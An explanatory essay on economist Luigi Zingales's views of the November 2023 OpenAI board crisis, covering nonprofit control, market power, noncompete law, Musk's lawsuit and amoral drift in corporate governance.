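# Luigi Zingales on the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 and nonprofit control

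## The firing of Sam Altman and what Zingales has said about it

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board of directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night the board had agreed to take him back, after almost all the staff had threatened to leave and investors had pressed for him to be reinstated. The board belonged to a charity and had no duty to make a profit for investors, yet it legally controlled a business worth about $80 billion.

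Luigi Zingales, a finance economist at the University of Chicago, first discussed the firing a month later and returned to it or its consequences three more times by April 2025. He is interested in whether a company's legal structure can hold a commercial AI developer to a public purpose. OpenAI is a good case because its founders and lawyers had tried unusually hard to build such a structure.

### A charity in control of a company

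Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. It was legally a tax-exempt charity, incorporated in Delaware without stock. Such an organization has no owners or shareholders, as Zingales explains in *Profit or Purpose?*, an episode of Capitalisn't, the podcast he co-hosts. Donors fund the work but receive no share in it, and a board of directors must ensure that the money and the research serve the public.

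OpenAI could not raise enough money from donations. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff in the coming years, and that no existing legal form suited a laboratory that wanted both investors and a mission. It therefore created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, under the charity. Investors and employees could hold stakes in the company and earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in. Any return beyond that belonged to the charity. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors, and OpenAI expected it to be lower in later rounds.

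Bethany McLean, the journalist who hosts the podcast with Zingales, illustrates the cap with an investor who put in $10 million and can receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the last $500 million would go to the charity. McLean laughs at the words "at most", and Zingales calls the cap "almost infinite return". Their reaction is justified, because a limit this high matters only if the company becomes one of the most successful investments in history. Short of that, an early backer of OpenAI had much the same reasons to want profit as a backer of any other start-up.

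The more serious restraint was nonprofit control, which gave the charity's board, not the investors, the final say over the for-profit company. OpenAI's 2019 announcement describes the arrangement. The new company's first obligation was to the aims of the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. Every investor and employee signed papers accepting that this obligation came before their financial stake, even if they lost all of it. The papers opened with a warning to that effect in a large purple box. Only a minority of the directors could hold a stake in the company at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

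Directors of any corporation have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for those they serve. In an ordinary business, that means roughly the company and its shareholders. OpenAI's charter instead reads, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, explains that shareholders who think a board has made a bad decision can normally vote the directors out, but OpenAI's investors could not. The charity's bylaws allowed a majority of the directors to remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting.

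Microsoft accepted these terms. By 2023 it had committed up to $13 billion, including $10 billion announced that January, according to the Financial Times reporting quoted in OODA Loop's *How Microsoft’s multibillion-dollar alliance with OpenAI really works*. The $13 billion was the most Microsoft had promised to invest, though many accounts, including Confino's, treat it as money already invested. Microsoft got no board seat in return. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the guest on *Profit or Purpose?*, says that Microsoft held economic rights but no actual ownership.

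### The five days in November

The board had six members at the start of November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, the board's chair; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three other directors had left earlier that year, so four votes made a majority.

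On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders used those votes to remove Altman as chief executive and as a director, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. OpenAI (2023) said the same day that they removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities. The directors also removed Brockman as chair. They meant him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned within hours. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Microsoft’s answer to OpenAI inquiry* (2023) that Microsoft had only minutes' notice of the announcement and no part in the decision.

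The directors gave no details. According to one press account, Sutskever worried that Altman was rushing products to market without weighing the risks. In May 2024 Toner said publicly that Altman had withheld information from the board, for example about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In the spring of 2026 she and Sutskever testified in a lawsuit that Musk had brought against OpenAI. Toner denied that there had been a single cause and described "a pattern of behavior", which she said "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying" and accusing Altman of setting executives against each other. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting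 him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports both testimonies. These later accounts come from two of the directors who fired Altman. A law firm that the next board hired to review the events concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal.

Investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday 19 November he returned to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The directors turned him down that night and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive. Microsoft then promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them at a new AI research subsidiary.

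That offer gave the staff an alternative employer. On Monday 20 November an open letter circulated in the company, and its signatories threatened to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed the firing. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed, according to a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Another common figure is 745. The Associated Press saw a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). A few weeks later Zingales put the number at 600, which is too low.

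The signatories also alleged that when the company's remaining executives urged the board to resign, the board answered that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever signed the letter three days after he had helped to remove Altman. At the 2026 trial, he said he had signed it to try to save the company from destruction.

On the night of Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return under a new board, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*. The formal announcement by Altman and Bret Taylor, *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, followed on 29 November. It listed three directors: Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Sutskever, Toner and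 McCauley left the board. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back then, though Altman rejoined the board the following March.

Three of the four directors who fired Altman lost their seats and the fourth, D'Angelo, kept his, though people often say that the whole board was replaced. McLean comes close to saying so in *Profit or Purpose?*, where she writes that Altman asked in exchange for his return "to replace all the personnel on the board". Whatever he asked for, he did not get all of it. D'Angelo was still holding out with Toner and McCauley when the staff demanded that they resign, but he went on to sit on the board that took Altman back. WRAL TechWire described him as the sole remaining director from the board that had ousted Altman.

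After the crisis, Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer seat on OpenAI's board, where it had previously had no seat. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that it had confidence in the company's direction and no longer needed the role, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). The events of November 2023 changed the board's membership but not OpenAI's legal structure. The charity's board still controlled the company, its charter still put humanity first, and early investors' returns were still capped.

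### Zingales and the record of his views

Zingales holds a chair in entrepreneurship and finance at Chicago's Booth School of Business and has worked for much of his career on corporate governance, the study of who controls companies and for whose benefit. He and the economist Oliver Hart coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of a company with social aims to lose them under market pressure. *Artificial Intelligence*, a *Harvard Law Review* survey of legal developments, applies the idea to OpenAI. It suggests that the company may already have drifted far from its first commitments, because a powerful investor and an irreplaceable workforce were able to reinstate Altman.

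He has discussed OpenAI's governance in four places:

- 21 December 2023: Capitalisn't's *Who Controls AI?* (2023), a podcast interview with the economist Sendhil Mullainathan about who should govern AI after the crisis.
- 5 March 2024: "Why Musk Is Right About OpenAI", a column for the Chicago publication ProMarket in which Zingales defends Musk's lawsuit on economic grounds.
- 18 February 2025: Chicago Booth Review's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* (2025), a replay of the Mullainathan interview with a new discussion, in which Zingales says he was wrong to expect a few firms to dominate AI.
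- April 2025: *Profit or Purpose?*, the conversation with Chan Loui about OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control, whose text in the Chicago Booth Review carries the date 21 April.

His view of the crisis is known from these four items. No article by him from the week of the firing has been found in the American or Italian press, nor any comment on the firing after April 2025. Capitalisn't has returned to AI since then, for instance in *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI*, but that episode is about hype and a possible investment bubble. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, as Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone*. In May 2026 Musk's claims failed because he had brought them too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Zingales had made arguments about both matters beforehand, but no comment from him on either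 outcome has been found.

The text of the first interview survives in the February 2025 replay, which may be shorter than the original broadcast. The replay ends with a new conversation between the hosts in place of whatever they said to each other in December 2023, so Zingales's first thoughts on the crisis are available only in what he said to a guest.

Very little of this material deals with the five days themselves, and the column does not mention the firing. In *Profit or Purpose?*, McLean tells the story and calls the board "toothless". Zingales says there that Toner, a member of the old board, "is vindicated" because she had warned from the beginning that OpenAI was going too fast. That fits the charter, which he reads as a promise of safe AI and not of fast AI, but it fits less well with Toner's later testimony that the trouble was Altman's lack of candour and his resistance to oversight.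 The difference matters for Zingales's question. Dismissing a chief executive over the pace of development is a judgement about the mission on which reasonable directors might disagree, but a board cannot make any such judgement if it cannot trust what the chief executive tells it, whatever its charter requires.

Zingales commented most directly in the first interview, where he told Mullainathan that the turmoil had left him "very humble" about governance as a remedy. He had thought OpenAI's charter "the best idea" of its kind, and as far as he knew a board with a duty to humanity still governed the company, yet the people there "seem to behave in a very different way". To explain this, he first pointed to the employees, whom California law left free to leave and work for a competitor.

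## Power on paper and power in practice: why the board lost

Zingales made the point about California law as part of a larger argument about market power. In the interview, Mullainathan, then his colleague at Chicago, had proposed that the law should leave algorithms alone and make whoever uses them liable for the harm they do. Zingales agreed that this would deal with harm, but he thought such rules come too late to influence what companies build. He wanted to influence that by intervening in the companies' governance, but OpenAI had already tried the best version of this approach he knew of, and it had not worked.

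### The argument from market power

His explanation, in the text that Chicago Booth Review published, has five steps:

1. In a perfectly competitive market, which anyone can enter and where no single firm matters much, OpenAI would not have needed $13 billion from Microsoft. It could have remained a charity.
2. In such a market OpenAI could also have let Altman and most of the staff go, and hired other people.
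3. OpenAI could do neither. The market is therefore not competitive, and since it is not a monopoly either, it is an oligopoly, a market dominated by a few firms.
4. The few people who run those firms have "a disproportionate amount of influence on the future of humankind".
5. Liability rules cannot direct where the technology goes, so the governance of those firms matters.

He added that he did not know what kind of governance would work, except that it had to reach beyond a single company.

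The first step proves less than Zingales wanted. Needing a lot of money is not a sign of market power, since airlines raise huge sums and still compete fiercely, while a dominant company can often pay for its growth out of profits. OpenAI's need for money shows that Microsoft had power over it. That need supports the idea of an oligopoly only indirectly, because few organizations can afford to build a leading model if it costs billions. This argument depends on the cost staying high, and Mullainathan expected it to fall.

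If anything, the second step points the other way, because the staff's threat to quit is better evidence of OpenAI's weakness than of its power over anyone else. If a few firms had really controlled the market for AI researchers, OpenAI's staff would have had little choice of employer. Instead, Microsoft offered all of them jobs within three days of the firing. Only a company of Microsoft's size could have made that offer, but the threat still worked because another employer wanted the staff.

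Zingales had explained this kind of defeat long before, without relying on market structure. In *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, Rajan and Zingales (2001) discuss the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Its institutional investors disliked the agency's direction and tried to discipline the chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay, as they were legally entitled to do. He left, many key executives and some important clients went with him, and the investors lost a sizeable part of the business.

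Their theory is that power in a company comes from controlling whatever the company cannot work without. If that is a factory, the legal owner has the power, because a court will enforce the title. Nobody can own people in that way. Saatchi's talent gave him some power directly, and he had more because colleagues and clients were used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him.

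OpenAI fits this account closely, because its value lay in its researchers and in the computing that Microsoft paid for. Aspan (2023), in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*, quotes the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who wrote during the crisis that the board had all the governance rights and the investors had none. "But they have the money," he added. The directors could control the legal entities forever, he wrote, but he saw no point in that if everyone left for Microsoft. Aspan concludes that the side with the money usually wins. At OpenAI, the investors' money would have mattered much less if the staff had not been willing to leave for Microsoft.

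Nonprofits sometimes control businesses without trouble. Aspan mentions the clothing company Patagonia and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, where the business earns the money that pays for the nonprofit's work. But OpenAI's business still depended on outside funding, so its board had to keep its backers.

Rajan and Zingales also argued that choosing the chief executive and setting the pay is not enough, because a board has to acquire power before it can use any. They suggested that directors help decide who reports to whom and who sees which clients, so that the company does not depend on one person. OpenAI's three outside directors had careers elsewhere, and their main tool on 17 November was a vote. The 2001 article also suggested giving employees shares that they keep only if they stay. That suggestion looks worse after the crisis, because OpenAI's employees held stakes in the company, which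 gave them a reason to defend its value against the board.

### Would a noncompete agreement have saved the board?

California does not enforce noncompete agreements, which bar employees from joining a rival for some time after they leave. Altman and the hundreds of employees who threatened to go with him were therefore free to work elsewhere, a freedom that Zingales said "creates your problem on steroids". Oliver Hart had remarked to Zingales how different the affair would have been in Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters. Zingales took this to mean that if Altman had worked for Microsoft there, he could not have left to work for someone else.

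Washington did enforce noncompete agreements in November 2023, but state law limited them. Employers had to disclose the agreement by the time the employee accepted the job, and courts had to presume that any term over 18 months was unreasonable. The law also protected employees who earned less than a threshold, which the Washington Department of Labor & Industries' *Non Compete Agreements* page gives as $116,593.18 a year for 2023. Most AI researchers would have earned far more. Altman was an exception, because he told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that OpenAI paid him enough for health insurance and that he held no equity, and the law counted only pay from the employer trying to enforce the agreement. A Microsoft salary would have put him over the threshold.

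Microsoft's own policy is a stronger objection to the comparison. In June 2022 the company said that it was removing noncompete clauses from its US employment agreements and would not enforce existing ones, except for its most senior leadership ("Partners and Executives") (Pannoni and Coleman, 2022, *Microsoft announces four new employee workforce initiatives*). At Microsoft in 2023, a noncompete clause might therefore have bound someone of Altman's rank, but not most of the people who would have followed. The board could have survived losing Altman, whom it had just dismissed, but not the loss of nearly everyone else.

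Even if OpenAI had been a Washington company and had bound its whole staff with noncompete agreements, they could still have resigned, because such agreements keep people from joining rivals but do not force them to stay. Employees would have had more to lose by leaving, and fewer might have signed the letter. But if they had left anyway, the directors would have had to sue hundreds of people to enforce the agreements, and the company would still have had no employees. The agreements would also have made it harder for researchers to leave if OpenAI was neglecting safety, and such departures are one of the few ways staff can hold a company to its purpose.

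The difference between the two states will soon disappear. In March 2026 Washington's governor signed the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1155* (2026), which voids all noncompete agreements from 30 June 2027, including existing ones. The legislators argued that the agreements hold back innovation and wages. Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026) lists California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma as the states that already ban them. A board will need some other way to keep its staff through a dispute.

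### Mullainathan's objections

Mullainathan called the market "a free-for-all" rather than an oligopoly, and said that even perfect behaviour by OpenAI would not stop anybody else from developing AI. The disagreement began when Zingales likened AI to the first controlled nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced under the University of Chicago's football stadium in 1942 without telling the city. The main differences he saw were that the government had financed Fermi's work and that the war had given people a greater sense of responsibility to the nation.

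Mullainathan liked the comparison but saw two other differences. Enriching uranium is expensive, whereas he put the cost of training a language model at somewhere between $100,000 and $50 million, and falling. A bomb also does its damage in one place, while AI has uses everywhere, from medical advice to automated censorship. Governing OpenAI, Google and Meta well would therefore not cover developers in China, or people in Iran who can download and run a model.

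He granted that there was a case for an oligopoly, and thought the best argument was OpenAI's training data, which others would not have. He was less impressed by the billions spent on computing, because the cost of repeating what OpenAI had done a year earlier had already fallen a long way. He pointed out that the leading companies have a financial interest in appearing to be the only ones that matter. He also suspected that open models were closer to ChatGPT than they seemed, since OpenAI did extra work to make its product look good to ordinary users. This was a bold view in December 2023. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes Llama-2-70B, which Meta had released only that summer, as the first open model that approached the frontier.

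Mullainathan also objected to the word "nonprofit". When McLean asked whether the profit motive was always bad and whether a nonprofit would fix anything, he answered that the contrast between profit and nonprofit hides real disagreement over what is good for society. People at least agree on what profit is, but a nonprofit's structure leaves whoever happens to sit on its board to choose among rival ideas of the good.

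Zingales thought Mullainathan was exaggerating, because people disagree about many social questions but much less about doing serious harm to humankind. He gave the example of Facebook, which he said experimented with ways to keep users engaged and ignored the effects on young women and on persecuted minorities in countries such as Myanmar. Mullainathan replied that even adolescent mental health gets complicated quickly. He asked whether Facebook should remove photographs of very thin people in bikinis if there is evidence that they lead to eating disorders.

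Zingales then put his point in economic terms, describing a company that tries to maximize its profit minus *w* times the harm it causes, where *w* is the weight it gives to harm. Reasonable people can disagree about the right value of *w* and still know that zero is wrong. Zingales said that Facebook had evidence of the harm it caused and set *w* to zero.

This is a good answer for Facebook, but it does not help much with the OpenAI dispute of November 2023. Both sides gave humanity some weight, so a duty to humanity could not settle which of them was right. By the staff's account, the directors said that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission, and almost all the employees disagreed.

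The two economists had similar views on who should decide. Mullainathan said that if companies are to have directors for the public interest, the public might help choose them, and different companies could reflect different opinions. Zingales brought up citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen citizens deliberate on an issue. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, had argued for them on the podcast earlier that year. Mullainathan loved the idea. He imagined groups of citizens voting on particular design choices, and suggested trying the method first in an ordinary sector, such as utilities.

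An assembly could give a decision more legitimacy than six directors can. But it would have had no money or engineers to offer, and OpenAI's staff could have walked out on it as easily as on the board.

### DeepSeek and the retreat of February 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek said its model had matched OpenAI's performance at a fraction of the cost, and American technology shares fell sharply. Zingales reissued the interview the next month in response. "I think he was right, and I was wrong," he told McLean about Mullainathan. He now thought DeepSeek's success had settled their disagreement over barriers to entry.

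The retreat removes the third and fourth steps of his argument. If many organizations can build advanced AI, the people who run a few companies do not control its future, and better boards at those companies would not steer it. Zingales accepted that if American AI is regulated, developers in Europe, China or India will carry on. But he did not have to take back what he had said about OpenAI itself. The company still needed Microsoft's money and could not replace its staff, and Rajan and Zingales's theory explains why the board lost, however many firms are in the market. Competition makes the board's position harder, because a company with rivals close behind has less room to put its purpose before its revenue, which is the pressure behind amoral drift.

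McLean was not sure that DeepSeek had settled anything. She asked whether the newcomers were competing with OpenAI or only following fast, building on its advances without being able to overtake it. Zingales replied that even fast following changes a market. He noted that Bing, by contrast, never came close to copying Google's search engine.

Later evidence fits McLean's description well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) studied models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. For each, he found the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The true gap may be larger, since laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

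Other measurements give longer delays. Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* reports four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. It also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. If so, Zingales changed his mind just when the case for free entry looked strongest. But Raschka's figures do not show that the gap was smallest then, since R1 was 130 days behind at its release and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64.

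A few months hardly matter to many customers. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

At the frontier, the market is much closer to Zingales's original view. Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models and says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Investments have also grown enormously since Zingales cited Microsoft's $13 billion as proof that the market was closed to most people. Chicago Booth Review mentions a project that President Trump announced in January 2025, in which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank would build AI infrastructure in the United States with an initial investment of $100 billion.

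In February 2025, McLean asked why the large technology companies were planning to spend twice what the market expected if DeepSeek had made AI so much cheaper. Zingales attributed the spending to competition, saying that leaders spend more to stay ahead as rivals come closer. That is plausible, and it means that high spending alone does not show that the leaders are safe from challengers, though it does keep almost everyone else from leading.

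Zingales therefore conceded more than he had to. A new company can fairly easily build models that are a few months behind the frontier, but competing at the frontier is extremely expensive. Good governance at the four or five companies there could still affect what the most capable models do and when they first appear, though other companies would probably match those models' abilities within a year.

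### Liability and testing

Having lost confidence in boards, Zingales turned to remedies outside the company, and in February 2025 he took up Mullainathan's proposal that liability should fall on the users of AI rather than its makers. A doctor who lets a machine read X-rays would be liable for the cases it missed, and Facebook would be liable if its use of AI let a foreign government interfere in the country's affairs. Mullainathan had allowed for exemptions, for instance where patients have no other access to care, but Zingales was warier of them. He thought the United States was still suffering from Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post, and he expected the technology industry to push for similar protection for AI.

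He also wanted public agencies to test AI systems, so that courts and customers would not have to rely on the developers' claims. His model was the car crash test, which he credited in part to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. An agency runs the test and publishes the results, which have sometimes shown that bigger cars are not safer.

McLean doubted that either remedy would address the worst harms. A foreign government that uses AI to infiltrate the United States will not pay damages, and if AI wipes out jobs across whole communities, there is nobody obvious to sue. Because AI has countless uses, while cars have one main use, she thought the country might need "10,000 different bureaus" to test it, and then a new court system for the disputes they produced. Zingales answered that many such agencies already exist, including for medical devices and product safety, and need more expertise.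 McLean replied that Musk was then gutting the agencies, which Zingales agreed was a serious obstacle.

Strict liability could delay a safer technology, as one of Zingales's own examples shows. He said self-driving vehicles may already be more reliable than most drivers, but the head of a trucking company who would be liable for their accidents will probably keep the drivers. Zingales could accept some delay because he wanted to give workers time to adjust. He thought the best one could hope for was to slow the loss of jobs a little.

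Neither remedy determines what companies try to build, which was his original reason for caring about boards. He said he was "a little bit at a loss" on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He doubted that the government had experts who could oversee the industry independently, since people who choose to specialize in AI tend to be optimistic about it from the start. The testing agencies he proposed would have to hire from the same group.

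## Whether a written purpose can bind a company

In March 2024 Zingales had considered another outside remedy, letting a court hold OpenAI to the purpose in its founding documents. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court on 29 February, alleging that they had abandoned that purpose. Five days later Zingales defended the suit in his ProMarket column. He wrote as an economist and left lawyers to judge Musk's chances of winning. He did not want the law to discourage people from paying for things that benefit others.

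### A building for orphans

Zingales asks readers to imagine that Musk had given a charity a $50 million building for the free education of orphans, and that the charity had used it to open an expensive, for-profit child-care centre for the wealthy. He thinks nobody would dispute that Musk was in the right. Musk actually gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

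The real case is harder because OpenAI's purpose was vaguer. Its certificate of incorporation said that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which means publishing the technology for anyone to use and change. In 2023 OpenAI kept the design of its GPT-4 model secret, and Musk considered this a breach. But "seek to" requires only an effort, and "when applicable" doesn't specify who decides when the promise applies. OpenAI could answer that publishing the design of a powerful model would be dangerous, so secrecy served the public better. Zingales accepted that such words are hard to enforce, and noted that it is much easier to write binding terms for a school than for a future technology.

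He still thought the economic case was clear because OpenAI had given up public benefit for profit. His example oversimplifies the case. The child-care centre does nothing for orphans, whereas OpenAI's charity still controlled the company and was entitled to all profits above the investors' cap. A closer comparison would be a charity that opens a paid nursery in the building and promises the orphans whatever is left after investors have received up to 100 times their money. The donor could still object, but a court would have to estimate how much the orphans were likely to get.

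Zingales gave two public policy reasons for pursuing the case. If donors cannot trust charities to use their money as promised, they will give less. And if OpenAI's conduct goes unpunished, other founders will raise their first money as tax-deductible donations and turn commercial later. A donor in the 37 per cent tax bracket can save up to $3.7 million in tax by giving $10 million, so the public would cover more than a third of an ordinary start-up's seed money. Real charities would also lose gifts to these start-ups.

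The tax scheme is limited, though, because it works only while donors trust charities. Donors receive no shares, so anyone who foresaw the plan would do better to wait and invest. Every start-up that used the scheme would make donors more suspicious, which makes the loss of trust the more serious danger.

### Charities and public benefit corporations

Zingales thought the suit exposed a wider gap in the law that makes it hard to set up an efficient organization with goals beyond profit. Ordinary companies have several ways of disciplining managers. Stock options make managers richer when the share price rises. In a proxy fight, unhappy shareholders campaign for the votes to replace the directors. In a takeover, a buyer who expects to run the company better acquires control of it. A pure nonprofit has no shares, so it has none of these.

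About a decade before the column, Delaware and many other states introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. A PBC has shareholders, so all the usual corporate governance devices are available. Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that makes the Claude models, chose this form.

Zingales saw a weakness in the PBC form, which "enables but does not constrain" directors who want to pursue the purpose. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess directors' decisions unless there is a conflict of interest. Suppose a PBC's directors cut short a safety test to launch a product early, and say the revenue will pay for more safety research later. A shareholder may think this is a pretext, but the court will not reconsider the decision. People outside the company are in a worse position. *Amoral Drift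 in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter of the *Harvard Law Review*'s survey, points out that PBC law gives them no right to sue. The business judgment rule already lets directors of ordinary companies consider other people's interests, so some scholars think the PBC adds very little.

Zingales concluded that a public benefit corporation (PBC) works as long as a founder with social values stays in charge and keeps those values. His example was Patagonia. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, seems to have had the same worry, since in 2022 his family gave the company's voting shares to a trust and the rest to a nonprofit. Zingales believed that Altman had changed his mind, and that PBC status would not have prevented what happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's for-profit arm has since become a PBC, which the charity still controls.

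This argument is about directors who neglect the purpose, but in November 2023 OpenAI's directors believed they were serving it. They lost because the staff threatened to leave, and a stricter legal duty would not have given them more power over the staff.

### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, traced amoral drift to the threat of takeover, which can push a company to drop social aims that most of its shareholders support. They assume that many shareholders care about harm to others, but only when they feel responsible for it. Such a shareholder might vote to stop a company from polluting and still be happy to own shares in a polluter.

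In their example, a company can make $100 million cleanly, or $150 million while doing $60 million of damage to other people. The clean option is better for society, because the other is worth only $90 million after the damage. A shareholder with a vote compares $100 million with $150 million minus *w* times $60 million, where *w* is the weight they give to harm, as in Zingales's later exchange with Mullainathan. They vote for the clean option if *w* is more than five-sixths. If every shareholder had a *w* of 0.9, they would vote for it unanimously.

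Now suppose there are 100 million shares, worth $1 each while the company is clean. A bidder who cares only about money offers $1.20 for every share, and announces that after winning a majority it will force the remaining owners to sell at $1.10. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the result and reasons as follows:

- If the bid fails, I get $1.20 for a share that I can buy back for $1.
- If the bid succeeds, I get $1.20 by selling now and $1.10 by waiting.

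Selling is better in both cases. No owner feels responsible for the pollution, because it would have happened whatever they did. They all sell, the bidder makes $30 million, and the company becomes dirty, although every owner would have voted against it.

Takeovers can make clean companies dirty, but the reverse does not happen, because a rich person who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay $150 million for a business that would then earn $100 million.

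Hart and Zingales admitted that this kind of takeover had largely disappeared in the United States. Delaware courts had made it difficult to force out the remaining owners at a low price, and company defences known as poison pills in effect required bidders to win a vote. Hart and Zingales thought the drift might have weakened but could continue wherever directors wrongly believed they had a duty to maximize the share price.

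They also considered how a founder might prevent it. They were sceptical of mission statements and benefit corporations, largely because of the business judgment rule. They thought a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors works well in charitable foundations, because foundations mostly decide whom to give money to, but that in a business it can also protect incompetent managers. They preferred to let shareholders vote on important policy questions. OpenAI had instead put a self-selecting charitable board in charge of a business that needed billions of dollars.

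### How OpenAI differs

Nobody could have taken over OpenAI in this way, because its charity had no shares to sell. The pressure came through staff and capital. Zingales does not appear to have applied the term "amoral drift" to OpenAI himself. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter did in 2025. Roberto Tallarita, a scholar of corporate law, described much the same pressure in a ProMarket column on Musk's suit, but did not use the term.

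*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* blames "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who are essential to a company and also have a stake in its profits. OpenAI's employees had a lot to lose. A sale of their shares that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. During the crisis, outside investors were withdrawing from such sales and considering writing their stakes down to zero. Microsoft both invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing. *Amoral Drift* concludes that AI companies "may have solved for the wrong variable" by protecting their boards from shareholders.

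It acknowledges that this account of the crisis is speculative. Employees with valuable shares may have wanted Altman back for the money, but they may also have trusted him or thought the board reckless. The mechanism also differed from the one in Hart and Zingales's model. Shareholders in the model sell because each is powerless alone, whereas OpenAI's employees acted together, and each signature on their letter made their threat to leave more credible.

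Another part of the 2017 paper fits OpenAI better. Hart and Zingales questioned the common view that competition drives out good behaviour. Suppose a company makes 100 million units, at a cost of $1.50 each by a clean method or $1 by a dirty one, and the dirty method again does $60 million of damage. At a price of $2, the dirty method earns $50 million more, so shareholders vote for the clean one only if *w* is above five-sixths. If competition pushes the price down to $1.20, the clean method loses money, and the clean choice is to close the company. But the dirty method now earns only $20 million, so shareholders have less to give up and will vote to close if *w* is above one-third.

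Hart and Zingales warned that managers and workers might want the company to survive and could persuade shareholders to vote for its survival. If the staff were right that the board would accept the company's destruction, OpenAI had an extreme form of this conflict.

The paper also raises, but does not answer, the moral question of whether a company may do damage itself if a dirty rival would otherwise take its market and do the damage anyway. An AI developer that stays in the race because others would be less careful assumes that the answer is yes.

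The *Harvard Law Review* chapter suggests paying employees partly in shares, with more shares if the company meets safety goals. It recognizes that safety is hard to measure and that such awards usually cover three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. It also suggests raising money through bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps to its mission. The company could then pay people in cash, but few investors are likely to want such bonds.

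### Who should enforce the purpose

Like Zingales, Tallarita starts from the words "when applicable", and says the board obviously decides when they apply. A more careful donor could write a contract that forbids specific transactions, such as licensing technology to for-profit firms or giving executives stock options. But no contract can specify whom to hire as chief executive or when to fire them, and a company bound by too many rules could not compete in a fast-moving field. The directors will always have wide discretion, and outsiders cannot easily judge their character.

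Zingales proposes giving outsiders both the power to enforce a company's written purpose and a strong incentive to do so. He thinks state attorneys general, who enforce charities' purposes on the public's behalf, are too busy and understaffed. He also wants AI companies to disclose as much as listed companies do about their ownership, executive pay and major contracts. He compares this to a constitution's checks and balances, which do not assume that officials are good people. He does not say who the outsiders should be, and he acknowledges that the problem may be insoluble. Until someone solves it, he thinks it could be "a fatal mistake" for policymakers to rely on AI companies to regulate themselves.

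### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

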